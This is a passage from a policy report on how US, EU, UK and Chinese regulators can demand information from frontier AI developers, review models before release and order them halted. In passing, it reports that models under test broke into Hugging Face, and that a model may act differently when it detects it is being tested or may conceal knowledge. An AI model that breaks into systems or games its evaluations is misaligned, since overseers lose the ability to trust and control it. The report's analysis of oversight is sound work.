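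Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to report on their business and practices even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to give Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to supply details of three multibillion-dollar AI partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Meta and X.AI, how they test and monitor their products for harm to children before and after release. A practical reason for questioning so few companies is that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get White House approval before putting identical questions to ten or more.

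A 6(b) study would suit frontier risk quite well. The FTC could ask the leading developers what they found when they tested whether their models would help with biological weapons, and it would not have to accuse any of them of deception.

### Requests, audits and inspections in Europe

Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can send a company in a competition case either a simple request for information or a formal decision requiring it. The company must answer a formal decision but may ignore a simple request, although it faces a fine if it answers with false or misleading information. The regulation also lets the Commission inspect a company's offices without warning. Inspectors may search and copy records in any medium, seal rooms and ask staff to explain what they find. They need a court's permission where national law requires it, and always for a private home.

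Companies sometimes obstruct these visits. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. The Commission has similar inspection powers under its rules on foreign subsidies. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report that it has accused the shopping site Temu of withholding records about its IT systems, among other things, during a visit in Ireland.

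The Commission can also open a sector inquiry when a whole market seems to be working badly. It began its 2008 inquiry into medicines with surprise inspections, though it suspected no particular company. It could question every large AI developer this way, but only to find out whether something was restricting competition.

A company can challenge a formal decision in the EU's General Court within two months. It has to comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. It can decline to answer a question if the answer would amount to admitting a violation, but it still has to hand over existing documents.

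Data-protection authorities can start an investigation on their own initiative. Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets them audit a company's data processing, order the company to provide information, and obtain access to personal data, premises and data-processing equipment. They must follow national procedure to enter premises, which in some countries means getting a warrant. The company can appeal to the national courts. Ireland's authority is the lead authority for most large American technology companies.

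Market-surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, have the most hands-on powers. Under Regulation 2019/1020 they can demand technical documents, inspect business premises unannounced, and buy samples under a false identity to examine and reverse-engineer them. Here too, a company can go to the national courts. These authorities are well equipped to check products such as toasters and toys, but many countries are not ready to use the same powers on AI. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point.

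The cost of refusal varies enormously between these laws. For comparison, here are the ceilings for a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion:

| Power | Most that refusal can cost | Company with €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Nothing until a court orders compliance, then contempt sanctions | No fixed amount |
| FTC 6(b) order | About $700 a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default | About $255,000 a year |
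| EU competition decision or inspection | 1% of turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay | €200 million, plus €2.7 million a day |
| GDPR demand for access | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | €800 million |
| Market-surveillance demand | Depends on national law | Varies by country |
| AI Act request for information or model access | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €600 million |

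Actual fines are usually far below these ceilings. The US figures also make refusal look less risky than it is, because lying under oath or destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and a listed company would have to explain a court fight with the FTC to its investors.

### Reading about a model and testing it

Documents can only show what the developer chose to test and write down. If the developer never checked whether a model helps with pathogens, an agency would have to test the model itself to find out.

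The FTC has no clear power to test a model without its filters. Its staff can open an account and try a chatbot, but only the public version with its filters on. The FTC could argue that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are data stored in a medium and therefore count as documents. A court might agree, but the agency would also need the hardware and skill to run the model. Similarly, EU competition inspectors may search a developer's computers for records, but Regulation 1/2003 has no provision for running experiments on what they find.

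A data-protection authority can go further, but only on matters of data protection. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, advised them in December 2024 to examine whether someone could extract personal data from a model, including by asking it ordinary questions. An authority could reasonably use its access to data-processing equipment to test this, but it would have no comparable reason to test the model's knowledge of virology.

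Market-surveillance authorities can test products. For a high-risk AI system, the AI Act also lets them get full access to the data used to train and test it, and to its source code if other methods of checking it have failed. However, the July 2026 amendment postponed most of the duties they would be checking.

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act are the important provisions for frontier models. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider's lawyers can send the answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

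Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after its Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, has sent it a formal alert. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats such an alert as the trigger, but the words "in particular" in *Article 92* suggest that the AI Office can investigate without one.

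How much an evaluator learns depends on the kind of access. Through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model, the evaluator sees only the answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission request source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. That should be enough to test a model without the filters that public users face, and perhaps to look for knowledge that the model conceals in its answers.

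The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluation, because the provider could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

A provider can object in several ways, all of them slow. It can ask the Commission for more time, argue that an outside expert isn't independent, or ask the General Court to annul the decision demanding access. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

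The AI Act is weaker for models in internal deployment, because both articles apply to "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The AI Office could probably ask about an unreleased model if the answers helped it to judge a released one, for instance because the same security team protects both. A company could much more easily challenge a demand to test a model it has never released. The FTC can request records about a model whether or not it has been released, as long as the records are relevant to a possible violation, such as a false statement about how safely the company runs its tests.

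### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks from their products. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, although it probably changed what the agency wanted to know.

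On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also said that the FTC planned to make executives testify and to send demands later to third-party AI organisations. These organisations could include the outside evaluators that test models for the developers and keep their own results.

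An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day and said they concerned potential consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes OpenAI as promising to "engage constructively with the FTC". She found no statement from Anthropic in the reports.

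The four subjects look like preparation for a deception case. The marketing materials and privacy policies would show what each company promised, and the records of incidents and safeguards would show whether it kept its promises. The FTC had already investigated OpenAI in much this way in 2023, when it sent the company a 20-page demand about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and about a leak of user data. Two years later, it had not announced a case.

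On October 26 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and unnamed individuals at other AI companies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, notes that Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors the same day. The company had warned in its offering documents that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

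FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's goal for the investigation is unclear. He has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, and he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, which in October told the industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. But Walker reports that Ferguson also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. The same internal test results might show that a company had understated a danger to its customers or overstated one to politicians. A commercial deception case would fit the first much better.

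### The AI Office's first requests

Press reports differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests, who received them and what they covered. The most likely date is August 24, 2026, three weeks after the office's powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. News of the requests became public on August 26. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives September 1, the day the Commission confirmed the requests to reporters.

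Press reports disagree about what the questions covered. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes two separate sets of questions. In that account, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety.

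Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which contains the safety obligations. So 30 is probably the total number of companies that got a letter, and a smaller group also had to answer questions about frontier risk. Headlines about 30 companies facing a safety inquiry were therefore likely exaggerated.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered cybersecurity and the physical protection of models against theft by "humans or AI". The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

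The Commission has not named any recipient. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. It had also been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but *More than 30 AI companies were covered* says the Commission would not say whether they were on the list. The companies behind the summer's worst incidents quite possibly received no formal letter.

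The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term that seems to be borrowed from competition law. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a further request. Article 91 contains no such two-step procedure. Under it, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so the gentler approach seems to be a choice. Under the implementing regulation, even a simple request restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a total of ten years.

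### Too few people for the task

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen that gave the AI Office more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reports that the office was adding 38 people, which may refer to the same unit or a further expansion. By any of these counts, the number of people available to test frontier models is in the dozens.

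The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Dividing thirty-six people evenly among them would leave nine for each risk, who would have to cover every leading developer and keep up with new models every few months. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May 2026 that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". They were right, although the comparison is a little unfair, because the office can check a few of a developer's tests and question the developer closely about the rest instead of repeating them all.

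The European Commission can also get help. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who will support model testing. But the people with the most practice at testing frontier models have often worked for the developers. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. If it applies this rule strictly, it will lose some of the best candidates.

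Before August 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Companies could refuse access at the time, but they now risk a fine if they do. The AI Office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be the easiest way for a small team to learn which documents to request.

The FTC has more staff but a far wider job. Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that he was reducing the agency to about 1,100 people, who deal with mergers, scams, privacy and much else. Most are lawyers, economists and investigators. They can compare an advertisement with an internal memo, but the FTC would have to hire consultants to judge whether a biology evaluation was any good.

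### Safety records that an agency can't act on

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. The FTC can demand those results because they help show whether OpenAI's statements about safety are true. If OpenAI had instead released the model and described the results accurately, the FTC could not have charged it with deception, even with a full record of the danger. The FTC could have tried to bring an unfairness case, but it would have had to show that injury to consumers was likely.

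The relevance test for a demand is loose because regulators don't know at the start of an investigation what they will find. Company lawyers complain that this allows fishing expeditions, and the complaint is fair when a demand runs to 50 pages. But a stricter test would make it almost impossible to discover a false safety claim, because only the company has the records that would prove it false.

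Even when the FTC can't use records itself, it can share them with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, and Congress can ask for them. A state attorney general suing for public nuisance could do more with evidence of a dangerous model than the FTC can. But the FTC can't publish the files to warn the public, because the law protects trade secrets and other confidential material.

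An investigation can also change a company's behaviour before anyone proves a violation, as Anthropic's warning to investors about design changes suggests. That might be good for safety, but it depends on the priorities of whoever runs the FTC, and a company confident of its legal position can refuse to change.

European law is stricter about reusing evidence for a different purpose. The Commission may use information from a competition investigation only for the purpose for which it was collected. If its inspectors found alarming test results during a cartel investigation, the AI Office could not simply use them as proof of a breach of the AI Act. It would probably have to request the same documents from the provider under Article 91.

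## Review before a model is released

In an ex ante review, a company has to apply to the authority and wait for an answer before it releases a product, whereas a demand for information usually arrives after the product is on sale. A full review has four parts: a duty to file, a waiting period, a standard that the company has to meet, and someone with the power to refuse. An authority that can't refuse can only give advice, and it may still be reading the file months after release if there is no waiting period.

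| Regime | Duty to file | Waiting period | Standard | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Yes, above a size threshold | 30 days, longer if the agency wants more documents | Effect on competition | A court |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Registration for most, from December 2027 | Only where an outside body certifies | Safety and rights requirements | The outside body, if there is one |
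| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Nobody before release |
| GDPR | Only if the company finds a high remaining risk | 8 to 14 weeks | Data-protection rules | The data-protection authority |
| General consumer law | None | None | None before sale | Nobody |
| US drug approval | Yes | Until approval | Safety and effectiveness | The Food and Drug Administration |
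| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for many public services | Until the service is listed | Mostly acceptable content | The internet regulator |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Classified tests of cyber capability | Nobody |

### Mergers

Competition law has all four parts, but its review applies to transactions. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both parties to a large acquisition to notify the FTC and the Justice Department. The basic threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million.

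Suppose a cloud company wants to buy a frontier developer for $20 billion. Each company files a description of its business and the studies its executives used to judge the deal's effect on competition. The companies then have to wait 30 days. Most deals then go through, but in about 2% of cases the antitrust agency reviewing the deal issues a "second request" for far more documents. This extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, which can take most of a year. To stop the deal, the agency has to persuade a judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition.

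A dangerous model would not be a reason to block the deal, and a developer that trains the same model with its own money does not have to file because it has made no acquisition.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI without assessing the effect on competition. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI without buying it outright. UK law doesn't require companies to report mergers, so the CMA had to raise the question itself, and in December 2023 it asked for comments on whether the partnership amounted to one. It can investigate a deal only if one company gains a new level of control over another. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 and had not since gained actual control. It therefore had no power to investigate, though it added that this did not clear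 the partnership of competition concerns.

The CMA took 15 months to reach this conclusion. In that time OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, and no merger authority had reason to review them.

### Where the AI Act's high-risk systems fit

Product-safety reviews differ mainly in who does the checking. Manufacturers check many toys themselves, an outside certifier helps check elevators, and a public authority decides on new medicines. Under the AI Act, manufacturers check most high-risk systems themselves.

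*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* explains that providers certify their own systems for nearly all the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring. The exception is biometric identification, which has a procedure for outside certification, but a provider that fully applies the official technical standards can still choose to certify itself. AI inside a product that the EU already regulates goes through that product's procedure, so the certifier who checks a riskier medical device also checks its AI. These certifiers, called notified bodies, are testing organisations that a member state designates and the provider pays.

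None of these checks is compulsory yet, because the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already lawfully on sale by the relevant date can stay on sale without certification until its design changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to launch just before the deadline, although one that keeps improving its system will soon lose the exemption. Most AI systems will never need this kind of review. An estimate made while the European Commission was preparing the Act was that 85% of them would face no requirements.

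### Data protection and consumer law

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the remaining risk is high enough, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data-protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to reply, can extend this by six weeks, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If the planned processing would break the GDPR, the authority can use any of its ordinary powers, including a ban on the processing.

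On paper this is a full review, and it can come early because training a model on personal data already counts as processing. Its weakness is that the company decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to trigger the review, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient.

The impact assessment has been more useful as a document authorities can request. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's authority said it had not seen one. Bard launched a month later. In 2024 the same authority opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an assessment before training PaLM 2, an earlier model. Like the authority's other powers, this review covers only personal data.

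General consumer law has no review before release. The closest equivalent is that the FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for a claim before they make it, but companies keep that evidence on file until the agency asks for it.

### What the AI Act requires before a model's release

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips and plan training runs months ahead, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines call for an estimate of the total before the main run begins, so the notice can arrive long before release. In the notice, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument.

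The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model can do. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks also apply before release, but the provider only has to keep the documentation ready for the AI Office. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice also commit to sending the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in exceptional cases. Even a signatory that sends the report before release could release the model later the same day.

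The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported in August 2026 that the Commission "can now demand to evaluate models before regional release". The text of the AI Act doesn't support this. Article 92 has no step tied to release, and nothing in the Act requires a provider to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The AI Office's authority under Article 92 is clearest once a model is on the market.

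The Commission can ask for early access, and a company that already sells other models in the EU has reason to agree, because the Commission can restrict a model after release. Anthropic eventually shared Mythos in June 2026, even without the threat of a fine.

The 2026 amendment may have caused some of the confusion, because it does make the AI Office responsible for testing certain AI *systems* before sale. These are high-risk systems that need outside certification and are either built on the company's own general-purpose model or part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the tests to notified bodies. For systems built on a company's own model, the amendment excludes AI in regulated products, which leaves biometric identification as the main case. If OpenAI built a face-recognition system on one of its models, a notified body might have to test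 the system before sale, but nobody would have to approve the underlying model.

### Would drug-style approval work for frontier models?

American drug review was weaker at first than it is now. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for frontier AI, describes how a company in 1937 sold a liquid version of a common strep throat drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had 60 days to object. If the FDA did nothing, the company could sell the drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days, required evidence that drugs worked, and barred companies from selling a new drug without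 the FDA's approval.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether approval regulation would suit AI. They define it as regulation that requires a minimum set of experiments and makes a government licence depend on the results. Part of its value comes before any company applies, because companies that expect a hard test drop weak products early and pay for evidence they would not otherwise gather.

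The method suits a product that stays the same after approval and whose harms show up in experiments. It also works better when those harms fall only on the product's users and one company controls the product from the laboratory to the customer. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits poorly in all these respects, and they warn against simply copying the FDA.

Defining the product is hard because models keep changing. A pill contains the same molecule ten years after approval, but a developer retrains its model, connects it to new tools and lets customers adapt it. *Certified Safe* offers aviation as a precedent. The aviation regulator certifies a type of aircraft against a list of requirements agreed with the manufacturer, and must also approve major design changes. An AI regulator could do something similar, but it would have to decide which changes are major. The Commission's guidelines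 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, although someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

Carpenter and Ezell also stress that for some harms from AI, nobody can estimate the probabilities. Drug trials deal with ordinary risk. If none of the patients in a trial has a particular side effect, statisticians can put a rough upper limit on how common it is, with 95% confidence:

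highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of patients

A trial of 3,000 patients can rule out a side effect that affects more than one person in 1,000, because the patients in the trial resemble the people who later take the drug. But a model's worst users are unlike its testers and will try thousands of phrasings until one gets past the safeguards. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

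When models were weak, supporters of approval could reasonably reply that a regulator didn't need to know the probability of an attack. It could test whether people with the model completed laboratory tasks that people without it couldn't, and approve the model if they didn't. Once a model does give real help, the regulator has to judge the safeguards, and the sampling problem returns.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that approval suits AI because its harms can spread beyond users, but this seems at least as good a reason to require approval. FDA staff could retrieve the 1937 drug from pharmacies, but nobody can retrieve a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so any review has to happen before release. Theft or misuse before the review is a harder problem, so *Certified Safe* proposes that oversight start before training, when the regulator would check security and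 authorise the run. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on requirements and on an experiment for each one. Afterwards, the regulator would verify the results and issue a card setting out the conditions of use. The plan still depends on noticing if a company uses an unapproved model internally, which the paper lists among its main challenges.

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator that reviewed models before release would have few applicants to supervise. This is true even if several companies share responsibility for the finished AI product, including the developer, the cloud company and the businesses that build on the model.

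The largest remaining gap is the lack of a standard for deciding whether a model is safe to release. *Certified Safe* cites aviation's record of two deaths in American commercial flying since 2010, though a collision near Washington killed 67 people five months after the paper appeared. Aviation's requirements come from decades of crash investigations. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, so Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests first. They are probably right about full approval. Their argument is weaker against requiring developers to file test results and wait a short time before release, which is roughly the system Congress gave the FDA in 1938, because a regulator can learn a lot from reading those results.

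An approval law in the United States would also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts are suspicious of any law that requires a licence to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a state could review films before they were shown only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly and bore the burden of proof. Model weights look less like speech than films do, and an approval law with short deadlines and fast access to a judge would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

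### China's filing rules

China already has a form of clearance before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The wording leaves some doubt about whether providers must do all this before launch, but in practice the regulator expects them to. A provider applies through a provincial office, submits its test results and waits, often for months, until its service appears on an official list. By the end of March 2025, the list had 346 services.

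Technical requirements issued in 2024, which later became a national standard, are unusually exact. Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

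China's pre-release test is clear, but its purpose is to control public information. The list of risks starts with content that incites people to subvert the state and goes on to discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. No category covers loss of control over a model or practical help with a biological weapon, so a model with dangerous knowledge of virology could pass. The Interim Measures also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so internal deployment escapes review there too.

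### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order, which does not bind developers, gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order's section on this framework cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

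An earlier draft of the executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The president probably could not have imposed that alone. Just Security argues that the courts would have blocked a mandatory scheme unless it rested on an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Several bills in Congress would create the power to require testing, but none has passed.

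Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release matters most for these models because the developer can't take them back. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix problems.

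The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, already had separate agreements with major developers to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. Those agreements are also voluntary.

Critics on both left and right say that developers no longer have a real choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order an involuntary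 preapproval regime in practice.

The critics are right that developers face pressure, but it comes from the threat of export controls, a separate power with its own limits, rather than from the order. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. This informality may even leave companies worse off than a licensing law would. When the FDA turns a company down, the company gets reasons and can go to court. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no formal refusal to challenge, and the order states that it gives nobody enforceable rights against the government.

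Outsiders can't check how the reviews work either. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. The second question matters to the AI Office, which might want to test the same model in the same month. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two reached an agreement over documents in September. Despite the agreement, the administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

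## Orders to halt, recall, change or delete a model

Hardly any authority can block a frontier model's release, so regulators rely mostly on orders issued afterwards. To get a temporary order, the authority has to show only that it will probably win the case, and sometimes also that waiting would cause harm. A final remedy requires either a finding that the company broke the law or a settlement in which the company accepts an order without admitting a violation.

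| Remedy | What the authority must show | Who decides | How long one case took |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC preliminary injunction | Likely success, and a balance of interests in its favour | A federal judge | Five months, with a restraining order after one day |
| Interim measures in competition law | An apparent violation, and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition | The competition authority | Four weeks in Italy, six months in Brussels |
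| Urgent ban on data processing | An apparent breach of data-protection rules, and urgency | The data-protection authority | Ten days |
| US vehicle recall | A safety defect | Usually the manufacturer, under pressure from the regulator | 28 months |
| AI Act Article 93 | Necessity, and for some measures a serious concern about systemic risk | The European Commission | No deadline in the text |
| Model deletion | A violation involving the data or the use of the model | The FTC or a judge, usually by settlement | More than three years after the company stopped using the system |
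| Break-up of a company | A competition violation that milder orders would not cure | A US court or the European Commission | Nearly five years, after which the judge refused |

### Preliminary injunctions under section 13(b)

The FTC cannot halt a company's conduct on its own authority while a case is pending. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, it has to ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and weighs the interests on each side. The statute, *15 USC 53* (2014), does not require the FTC to post a bond to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the FTC has not yet filed an administrative complaint, it must do so within a period the judge sets, at most 20 days, or the order lapses.

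Private plaintiffs normally also have to show that they will suffer irreparable harm without an order. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, excused the FTC from this requirement in *FTC v. Consumer Defense* (2019), a case about mortgage relief. That ruling would probably govern a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Their lawyers would cite *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), in which the Supreme Court made the federal labour board meet the stricter traditional test. The FTC has a better answer than the labour board had, because section 13(b) sets out its own test.

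The test is lenient, but judges sometimes refuse the FTC's requests. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Loewen et al* (2012), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington remarked that the section gives the FTC significant power, but still denied its renewed request for a restraining order.

To seek an injunction, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. When the FTC sued the drug company Shire ViroPharma over conduct that had already ended, the appeals court held that a past violation and a likelihood of recurrence were not enough (Linebaugh, 2019). An older Ninth Circuit decision is more favorable to the FTC where a violation is likely to recur (Halm, 2022). The difference matters for AI companies because they can end some violations within minutes, for example by removing a false safety claim from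 a website. The words "about to violate" could also allow the FTC to seek an injunction before a release if it could show that the release itself would be deceptive or unfair.

A judge can act very quickly. According to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026), the agency sued on August 6, 2025 to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying another medical-device company, JenaValve. It got a restraining order the next day and an injunction on January 9, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order as Modified* (2026) froze a group of companies' assets before the judge had heard their side. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) describes the group as 15 corporations and eight people accused of selling app subscriptions with hidden recurring charges.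 Judges act without notice mainly when a defendant might move its money, so a large AI developer would almost certainly get a hearing first.

The FTC has used these orders against businesses that used AI as a selling point. Its list of AI cases includes Ecommerce Empire Builders, which a court temporarily halted and put under a receiver. State AG Report's *FTC Action Halts Alleged AI-Powered Earnings Scheme* covers a similar order against Automators, which promised high returns from online shops with AI built in. The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026) reports that the company agreed to a permanent injunction seven months later, which requires sworn compliance reports for 20 years. In these cases the FTC challenged sales pitches about easy income, so it did not need anyone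 to switch off a model.

The FTC would need an unfairness case to restrict a frontier developer's model itself. It would have a fair chance of securing an order to add one particular safeguard, but would need much stronger evidence for an order to take the whole model offline. The present FTC may not want an order of that second kind. When it dropped its order against Rytr, it quoted its chairman's earlier warning about "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle" (reproduced in Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*).

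### The orders to reopen WhatsApp

Companies such as travel agents use an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API to exchange messages with customers. Makers of AI assistants used it too. On October 15, 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, introduced terms that would shut out every general-purpose assistant except Meta AI, starting on January 15, 2026.

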